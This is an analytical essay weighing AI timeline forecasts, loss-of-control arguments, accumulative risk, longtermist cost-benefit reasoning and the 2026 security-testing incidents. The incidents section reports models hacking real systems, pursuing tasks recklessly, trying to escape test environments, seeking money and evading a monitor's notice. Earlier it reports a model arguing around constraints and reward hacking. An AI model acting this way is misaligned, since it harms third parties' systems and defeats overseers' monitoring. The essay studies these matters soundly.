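The panel's forecasts depend heavily on the milestone. The median expert predicted that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. That is twenty years before the same group's date for AGI.

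The different milestones explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. A system that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would easily pass the ability test in the panel's definition of AGI, and could fail the definition only on its price, its release or the panel's agreement. Lifland and colleagues give such a system a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20% by 2039, though medians from different questions don't combine exactly. Some of the remaining difference could reflect the dates, because the panel answered in April and May, six months before the other forecast. The rest is a real disagreement, and much of it seems to be about what happens after AI masters software and AI research. Lifland and colleagues think AI could then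 surpass people at nearly everything else within about a year, while the panel expects a much slower spread to other tasks.

Other definitions make forecasts even harder to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", to which forecasters gave a 95% chance by 2040. The test consists of exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, though the name suggests AGI. In the 2022 tournament, one question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

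The AI Futures Project based its November revision mostly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7, which matches 2 raised to the power 0.8. The same arithmetic gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. Under even their most aggressive model, from less than three months earlier, the chance of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%.

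Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. Most of their methods for extending the trend point to 2027, and one points to mid-2028, but the methods share data, so an error in the data could affect them all. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

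The panel's forecasts have a different weakness in that they may be too low. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of an Anthropic model. If the panel keeps underestimating progress in software, it may be underestimating progress in other work too, but a small error on coding is weak evidence about nurses' paperwork or the law.

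Neither date is tied to one side of the debate. The panel includes many kinds of expert, and someone who puts catastrophic risk first could accept its median of 2050, since work on a danger twenty-five years away might still need to start now. The AI Futures Project is on the catastrophic-risk side and wants an industry-wide pause. Its forecast assumes no slowdown, so it would no longer apply if that pause happened.

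### The argument that capability is not what decides

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption, shared by both forecasts, that knowing when AI will gain a capability is enough to estimate roughly when its effects will arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology* they separate three processes: researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use those products. They expect the third process to take decades and to limit how quickly AI has effects. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly forty years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around them. Learning in the real world is also slow. A program taught itself to play games such as chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they could not safely learn by crashing millions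 of times.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impact. Some readers took a disappointing OpenAI model as support for the thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these readers that they might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it. Kapoor and Narayanan now expect capabilities to "continue improving quickly", and with Bommasani they plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will be the bottleneck.

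Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so a "normal" technology can still have a major impact. Read that way, their view is less unusual than it sounds. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to electricity's, making this the most likely single outcome. But they also gave a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture's and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans.

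Events so far give the thesis some support. Capabilities ran years ahead of most forecasts, but total output and employment barely changed, as most forecasters had expected. Adoption has not been especially slow, though. By Todd's account, workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had predicted 4%. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. A prediction of diffusion over decades is also hard to test in three or four years.

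Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think those humans are close to the limit that chance imposes. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction can already be tested. In a mid-2025 Metaculus contest, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI bots by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that by summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from luck. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reverses his view of a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete. Neither is a neutral observer, since Alexander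 co-wrote *AI 2027* and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but Wilson's figures point the same way.

Parity with professional teams is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the bots will improve little beyond this point. If the bots pull well ahead over the next year or two, that prediction will have been wrong, which would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's wider claim that AI can surpass people by a large margin in only a few kinds of mental work.

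A harder problem for the thesis is that slow adoption protects people only from dangers that need wide adoption. An AI company that uses its own models for research has no hospital procedures to change and no regulator to persuade. If METR is right, AI companies have adopted AI quickly in their own research, where the AI Futures Project considers adoption most important. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, but they leave military AI out of their analysis. Whether a system inside one company could do enormous damage also depends on how a catastrophe would happen.

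"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance "become far more important" than catastrophic risks. The present-harms camp can use this argument without sharing Bender's low opinion of the technology or expecting slow progress in the laboratories. But the argument depends on the forecast that AI will spread slowly, so anyone who doubts that forecast will want another reason to put present harms first.

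### From capability to the chance of catastrophe

People disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Doubt about catastrophe is more common among people focused on present harms, though Marcetic and Mollick don't share it.

Nobody has shown that the people who forecast AI best agree about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Those questions also covered weapons and energy, so the comparison doesn't test judgment about AI alone. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

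Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk that advanced AI acts catastrophically against its makers' intentions *speculative*, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. A 10% estimate of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because no measurement now would remove most of the uncertainty. A speculative risk is not necessarily small, and the 2% estimate was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid.

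What fast progress should do to someone's estimate depends on why the estimate was low. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a catastrophe can happen only if AI first becomes better than top experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does. Two sceptics might both arrive at 0.8%, using invented numbers:

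| | Chance that such AI arrives by 2040 | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the capability | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Doubts the route to catastrophe | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |

Suppose the events of 2026 convince both of them that the chance of such AI by 2040 is 90%. The sceptic who doubted the capability has to raise their estimate of the risk from 0.8% to 36%, while the other raises theirs only to 0.9%. Forecasters have so often underestimated the pace of AI progress that anyone whose case against catastrophic risk was that advanced AI is centuries away has lost most of that case. Ruth's case is almost unchanged because she always expected capable models.

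Fast progress also does not make present harms matter less. The 20,000 people Owen's audits would protect lose just as much when a benefit wrongly stops, however quickly AI improves. More capable systems may also put more people in their position, if employers and welfare offices hand over more decisions. Short timelines could still affect how Owen spends the money. If vendors replace their hiring software every few months, a two-year audit will describe a product nobody uses any more, and he would do better to pay for continuous checks.

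## Causes: how AI would produce a catastrophe, and whether present harms lead to one

Two people can expect equally capable AI and still disagree about what it will cause. Ruth, unlike Karin, sees no way for capable models to cause mass death. In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, causal questions like this were the most common source of disagreement about existential risk.

Swoboda and colleagues separate two routes from AI to human extinction. In one, people use AI to cause a disaster, either deliberately, such as by making a biological weapon, or by accident. In the other, AI systems escape human control and pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Most of the disagreement is about this second route. Someone who finds it absurd that an AI system could turn against people can still worry about misuse, which requires only a malicious person and an AI system that helps them.

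### The argument for loss of control

The best-known versions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Swoboda and colleagues set the reasoning out in five steps, which reduce to three premises:

1. **Goals are hard to specify.** Developers cannot state exactly what they want, so a powerful system will probably pursue something else.
2. **Survival and resources help with almost any goal.** Whatever the system is aiming at, it will therefore try to keep running, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources.
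3. **Capability outruns correction.** By the time people notice the problem, the system will be able to stop them from fixing it.

Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people without malice, either to stop them from switching it off or to use the material in their bodies. The argument needs all three of its premises.

Russell illustrates the difficulty of specifying a goal with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The strongest objection is that developers can now describe a goal to a language model in ordinary English, and the model usually interprets it as they intended. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report an estimate by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini that agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned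 AGI to about 0.05%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also doubts that a superintelligent system would disregard the fact that killing all humans is wrong.

The reply is that a system can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Developers also shape a model's goals by rewarding answers that pass tests, not just by explaining what they want. The model can then learn to pass a test without doing what the test was supposed to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Anthropic found related behaviour when it examined the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. In about 2% to 3% of training episodes, the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it, most often by claiming that its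 compliance would not be tested.

Language models make goals easier to state, but developers still have to get models to adopt them. The premise holds in a weaker form than in the paperclip story. A model that cuts corners in a few percent of episodes has imperfect goals, but this doesn't show that its goals would be lethal if it were more powerful.

**Survival and resources.** In their Noema essay, Blake Richards and three colleagues object that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres. They expect a superintelligence to recognise this and protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. To do without people, it would need an economy that ran itself, from mining to chip-making, and robotics is developing far more slowly than software.

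But a system that depends on people can keep them working without leaving them in charge, and it stops depending on them if machines can do the work. One of the essay's own examples also weakens its case. To argue that intelligence is not what makes a species dangerous, Richards and his colleagues mention the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species. The example also shows that a species can destroy others without meaning to.

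A better objection is that something can be useful without being worth doing whatever it takes to get it. A system translating a letter gains almost nothing from owning a power station. The premise is much more plausible for systems that have open-ended goals or that developers have trained to persist at difficult tasks. Companies want agents that finish long tasks without help, so the second condition is not far-fetched.

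The mathematician Irving John Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off an "intelligence explosion", because each version would be better at designing the next. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that such growth runs into physical and economic limits. According to Bareis and colleagues, he cites slowing progress in computer hardware and research that yields less for the same effort, and he thinks an extraordinary claim like this needs extraordinary evidence.

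Thorstad's objection is strong against an explosion that continues until machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice. But the premise requires only that systems improve faster than people learn to check and correct them, and limits on growth help only if they take effect before that happens. Slower growth would also give people more time to learn to check and correct systems, if they used it for that.

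The argument also has an unstated premise that a system people cannot correct would use its power in a way that kills them. In the paperclip story, this follows because the system's goal requires unlimited material. A system that escaped control but whose goal required little might leave people alone. Defenders can answer that it would still have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. Ruth could accept all three numbered premises and reject this one.

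Bareis and colleagues criticise the whole way of reasoning about existential risk from AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that almost none discussed the chips, investment, institutions and politics on which AI depends. The papers tended to treat AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities simply grow. This is a fair criticism of that literature, but the search stopped in September 2024 and left out the books and blogs where much of the argument appears. The omission also doesn't make the papers' conclusions false. A chip shortage, for example, might delay a loss of control without preventing it.

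### The checkpoints argument

Some critics accept that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but think people would have many chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Richards and his colleagues argue that each major step towards an automated economy or autonomous weapons is a "natural checkpoint".

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that people can prevent a catastrophe by intervening at any of several checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, the argument goes, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.

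The premise that each checkpoint gives people an opportunity to intervene is weak. Swoboda and colleagues point out that four of the five checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists. By definition, it would plan and persuade better than any human, so it could hack into a weapons system without permission, or copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the remaining checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, more promising. But people would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before they finished it, and every developer would have to agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

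Swoboda and colleagues' answer on the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Between today's models and a system that can outwit everyone, there may be many systems that cause trouble but are easy enough to switch off, and people could learn from them. Swoboda and colleagues do not consider how long that period would last, which is partly a question of timelines.

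They also overlook how much the argument depends on the checkpoints being independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have an 80% chance of stopping the danger at each of the five. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. But if the same people make the same kind of decision at each checkpoint, commercial pressure that makes them ignore the danger once may make them ignore it every time, and then the chance that all five fail is close to one in five.

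Even a sound version of the checkpoints argument would show only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. Governments could have prevented many wars that they went on to fight. To justify giving loss of control a low priority, the critic needs to show that people probably *will* intervene. They are more likely to intervene if someone is watching for dangerous abilities, as Karin's tests are meant to do, so the argument is a better reason to fund the tests than to cancel them.

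### The human-frailty argument

Other critics trace the danger to careless developers, buyers who believe the hype, slow regulators, and malicious users. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, so reducing those failings would reduce the threat. The critics add that there are other good reasons to reduce them, so few resources need to go to AI takeover scenarios.

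Swoboda and colleagues accept that tackling ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks. They reject the conclusion that people should therefore focus on those failings instead of takeover scenarios, because the critic has not shown why people shouldn't work on both, and because studying takeover scenarios may be the only way to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt that every danger requires a human failing. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. The critic can call that a failing too, perhaps of coordination, but if every technological disaster counts as human frailty, the premise is true but gives little help in deciding what to fix.

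The argument has another flaw that they do not mention. If loss of control requires both a careless developer and a system with bad goals, fixing either would prevent it, so the same reasoning would also support fixing only the goals and ignoring the carelessness. Which one to work on depends on which is easier to fix, and nothing in the argument suggests that it is the carelessness.

Reducing a failing may also reduce the danger by less than it seems. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of making a mistake that causes disaster. The chance of disaster is then about 65%. If every company halves its risk, the overall chance falls only to about 40%. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises wherever safety depends on the least careful developer.

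### A catastrophe built from present harms

If present harms could themselves lead to a catastrophe, the two camps would have a reason to work on some of the same problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the most developed case for this. She calls the paperclip story and others like it *decisive*, because one powerful system causes a sudden disaster. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many AI systems do smaller kinds of damage that gradually weaken society, until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The mechanism has four steps:

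1. AI systems do separate, limited harm, for example by spreading disinformation, putting people out of work or leaking private data.
2. The effects spread between the economy, politics and the military, because these depend on one another.
3. The harms make each other worse. A government that expands surveillance may provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance and weaken democratic institutions in the process.
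4. Society becomes so fragile that a shock it could once have absorbed brings down several systems at once.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and people no longer trust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

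The scenario shows how the steps might fit together, but it is a poor test of whether accumulated harm matters, because an attack that blacked out three continents would be disastrous even for a healthy society. A better test would be to ask whether a country with high trust and stable employment would recover from the same attack. The scenario also includes AI-assisted bioterrorism, which could cause a catastrophe even without the other harms.

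Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that shocks spread quickly, but economies recovered from it, so it is weaker evidence that an interconnected world cannot recover.

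Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to predict by arguing that its complexity makes the account more realistic and calls for better monitoring. Her response gives a reason to study the process but no evidence that it is happening. She says that researchers still need to build simulations, check them against historical data and find warning signs that a threshold is near.

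Evidence gathered now could help test the accumulative account. The account would gain support if researchers found that AI harm in one area caused measurable damage in another, or that societies took longer to recover from similar shocks as they used more AI. It would lose support if the harms stayed local, trust was falling for reasons unrelated to AI, or scandals usually led to reform. The Dutch childcare-benefits affair could count for or against it. The affair gave the affected families good reason to distrust the state, but it also brought down the government. Researchers would have to find out, for example, whether those families later became less willing to follow official advice in an emergency, and whether the reforms restored their trust.

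Even if Kasirzadeh is right, only some present harms lead to catastrophe, as she acknowledges. Hiring software that rejects qualified women is unjust whether or not it weakens any institution. A present-day system can also cause a catastrophe without slowly eroding institutions first. In Marcetic's example, a chatbot error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

The causal claim could still change what people fund. Suppose Owen's audits, by keeping welfare offices trustworthy, reduced the chance of the fifty-million-death catastrophe by one in a million, as much as Karin's tests do. Karin would then choose the audits, because they would also protect 20,000 people. Nobody could measure a one-in-a-million reduction, so her choice would depend on how convincing she found the mechanism.

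### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that by late August models from at least three firms had done so, and that the industry was reconsidering how to test them. People who accepted these facts still disagreed about the cause.

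After OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the attack a "warning shot" against making models smarter. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) also quotes people who were less surprised, because OpenAI's staff had chosen to turn off some safeguards. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that investors take stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful.

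The psychologist Gary Marcus blamed OpenAI. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about how the company monitored its models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that talk of "rogue" agents is wrong and could hinder the official investigations, because it draws attention away from managers' decisions and towards the model's behaviour.

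Anthropic's own incidents provide more evidence about causes because the company published a detailed investigation. In four cases, it gave Claude models a practice exercise in breaking into a computer and told them they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

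When Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September, after further investigation, it withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The paper concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly.

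Experiments led it to change its mind. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. These results make an honest mistake less plausible, although they don't show exactly what the model "believed".

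Anthropic also thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. Different conduct by the firm would then have prevented them, but a better-behaved model might have done so too. One of the models did stop when it realised that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. The incidents may have depended on both the firm's conduct and the model's behaviour, so showing that one was necessary does not rule out the other.

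Two other cases weaken the view that a careless mistake explains everything. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be "highly isolated". In a UK AI Security Institute test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. In both cases, however, people had chosen to run the models with reduced safeguards.

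The incidents only partly support the argument for loss of control. The models pursued a task in ways that harmed other people, which fits the premise that goals are hard to specify. One model also looked for money to pay for something it needed, and this is a little evidence for the premise about resources. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Some models also tried to abandon the exercise, which would be surprising from a system intent on its own survival.

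The evidence is mixed on whether people can correct such behaviour. Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and compared Mythos 5 with two newer models.

| Share of simulated runs | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to escape the test environment during other computer work | 59% | 15% | 0% |

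The newer models behaved much better, which suggests that developers can correct the problem as models become more capable. But the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake, so the table doesn't show how they would behave if the stakes were real.

Anthropic's testing before release also did not reveal how serious the problem was, and the company did not find an incident from January until August. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to overlook many of its actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed it.

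A further experiment suggests that the two explanations are less opposed than they seem. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out. A version of an older model that researchers had trained to be more willing to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs. If flawed training makes models behave this way, "misalignment" results partly from decisions by the company that trained them. Marcus says that the so-called rogue agents do what their makers programmed them to do. That is true if he means that training produced their behaviour, but not if he means that anyone intended it.

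Nguyen and colleagues' concern about accountability applies whether carelessness or loss of control caused the incidents, because a company can be responsible for a model's behaviour without having intended it, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite. The causal dispute is about what will happen as models improve. If carelessness is the main cause, properly isolated tests and working safeguards should keep such incidents rare even with much more capable models. If loss of control is the greater danger, models will increasingly get past precautions that a competent firm has taken, and some will pursue aims that nobody assigned them. Anthropic has given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, which may help establish how much each cause contributed to the incidents so far.

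## Values: weighing certain harm now against a small chance of vast loss

Someone who puts present harms first and someone who puts catastrophe first sometimes care about different people, but they may also have identical values and disagree only about the probability of catastrophe. An onlooker can't easily tell which is true, because speakers often leave their values unstated. One way to separate the two cases is to hold the values fixed while changing the probability, and then do the reverse.

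### One probability, opposite choices

In the regulator example, the audits protect livelihoods and the tests protect lives, so they are hard to compare. Suppose instead that the audits cover software that hospitals use to decide who gets treatment, and that they would certainly prevent 10,000 deaths. The tests would reduce by one in a million the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, which prevents 8,000 deaths on average. These figures are illustrative.

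Karin values preventing a death on average as much as preventing one for certain, so at these numbers she switches to the audits. The two programmes would be equally good if the tests reduced the chance by 1.25 in a million, because 1.25 × 8,000 = 10,000. A colleague who shares all her values but expects a reduction of two in a million would choose the tests, though nobody could measure the difference between their estimates.

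Real estimates are much further apart. The worried group of forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the tests removed a thousandth of whatever risk there is, and every such catastrophe killed everyone, the sceptics would expect the tests to prevent 9,600 deaths and the worried group would expect them to prevent 1.6 million. The sceptics would narrowly choose the audits, while the worried group would think the tests 160 times better than the audits, even though the two groups had no moral disagreement.

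### People who have not been born

If everyone died, nobody would be born afterwards. *Longtermists*, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, count this as a loss in addition to the deaths. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a stronger claim in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, they argue that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future, even if the far future is defined as starting a hundred years from now.

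Their argument depends on how many people there could be. Humanity might survive until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now. If the chance of that is only 0.1% and ten billion people live in each century, the average number of future people is 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think the true figure is at least ten billion times larger, because people might settle in space or create conscious digital minds. Even with the lower figure, reducing the chance of catastrophe by one in a million saves 100 million future lives on average. The tests would save more lives on average than the audits if they reduced that chance by more than about one in ten billion.

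The argument also assumes that a life matters equally whenever someone lives it. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend this with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and two people in a hundred years. They think we should clearly save the two. US government analysts, by contrast, discount later benefits by up to 7% a year. At that rate, a life saved in ten years counts about half as much as one saved today, and a life saved in two centuries counts for almost nothing.

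Many people reject the idea that creating happy people is good in itself, and Southan's *Summary* of a related paper calls the question controversial. They may hold a *person-affecting* view, that what matters is how well things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Greaves and colleagues concede that on this view the loss of future generations would not be so bad, but reply that longtermists can still improve the lives of people who will exist, for example by ensuring that long-lasting AI systems have the right values. That reply applies to a future in which people survive without power, but not to the regulator's catastrophe, which leaves nobody to benefit.

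Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full. He objects that longtermists overestimate how many lives they can save, for three reasons:

1. **They confuse the risk over all time with the risk this century.** Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. To have even that tiny chance of lasting the billion years he assumed, humanity would need to keep the risk to one or two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.
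2. **They ignore other dangers.** People who survive one threat can still die from the next. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the average number of future people falls from 100 trillion to about 40 billion.
3. **They assume that the population will stay large.** Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. One projection that Thorstad cites suggests that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills them off.

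These corrections can be very large. In one published model, a $250 billion biosecurity programme costs between 13 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved. After correcting the first two mistakes and assuming a 20% risk per century, Thorstad gets between $250 and $3.1 million. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

In the regulator example, however, the tests would still save more lives on average than the audits. With 40 billion future people, they would save an average of 40,000 future lives and 8,000 present ones, compared with 10,000 for the audits. The tests would match the audits if they reduced the risk by about 0.2 in a million. Thorstad's corrections shrink the tests' overwhelming advantage so much that a modest change in the estimates could reverse it.

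The more dangerous the world is in general, the weaker the argument from future generations for avoiding any particular disaster, because fewer people will live after humanity avoids it. A longtermist who thinks the risk is very high therefore has to argue that it will soon fall and stay low.

### Whether concern about catastrophe needs longtermism

Critics sometimes attribute fear of an AI catastrophe to longtermism. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, test this by applying the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a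 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that these would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years, which gives a benefit of $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even to people who care only about Americans alive today.

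The weakest part of the argument is the assumed reduction in risk of a tenth of a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley call a low bar but don't derive. At most $10 billion of the package goes to AI research and governance, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. By the same arithmetic, the benefit to living Americans would justify the AI spending if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about two in 100,000, but someone who expected a reduction of only one in a million would reject it.

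In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers AI risk alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. Even so, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade, with no weight on future generations. When he varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the average optimal spending was 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, optimal spending falls to zero if the assumed risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

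Thorstad's three corrections don't affect these calculations, because they all concern people who have not been born. His claims about the far future are therefore compatible with Shulman and Thornley's claims about the present. Shulman and Thornley also reject the longtermist argument as a basis for government policy. They say it "overshoots", since it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies that would slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), however, suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

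So concern about catastrophe does not depend on longtermism. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about an AI catastrophe also weaken the practical case for longtermism.

However, a programme can be worth its cost without being the best use of the money. If Shulman and Thornley's package reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, at about $80,000 each. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets save a life from malaria for $5,000. Someone who counts everyone alive today equally could accept Shulman and Thornley's calculation and still fund bed nets first.

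Counting only living people can still justify taking a large risk with AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. When he allows for safety research that gradually lowers the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

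By the same arithmetic, a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would also be an improvement. Most people would reject that plan, because they care about who bears a loss as well as its total size.

### Who has the strongest claim to help

The present-harms camp emphasises that algorithmic harm falls mostly on people who are already disadvantaged. *Prioritarians* give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If the regulator counted each patient's life twice for this reason, the break-even reduction would rise from 1.25 to 2.5 in a million. Karin's colleague, who expects two in a million, would switch to the audits. Someone who expects 200 in a million would have to count each patient more than 160 times to switch. A catastrophe would kill the world's poorest people too, and in Bostrom's model, giving priority to the worse off is a reason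 to develop superintelligence even sooner.

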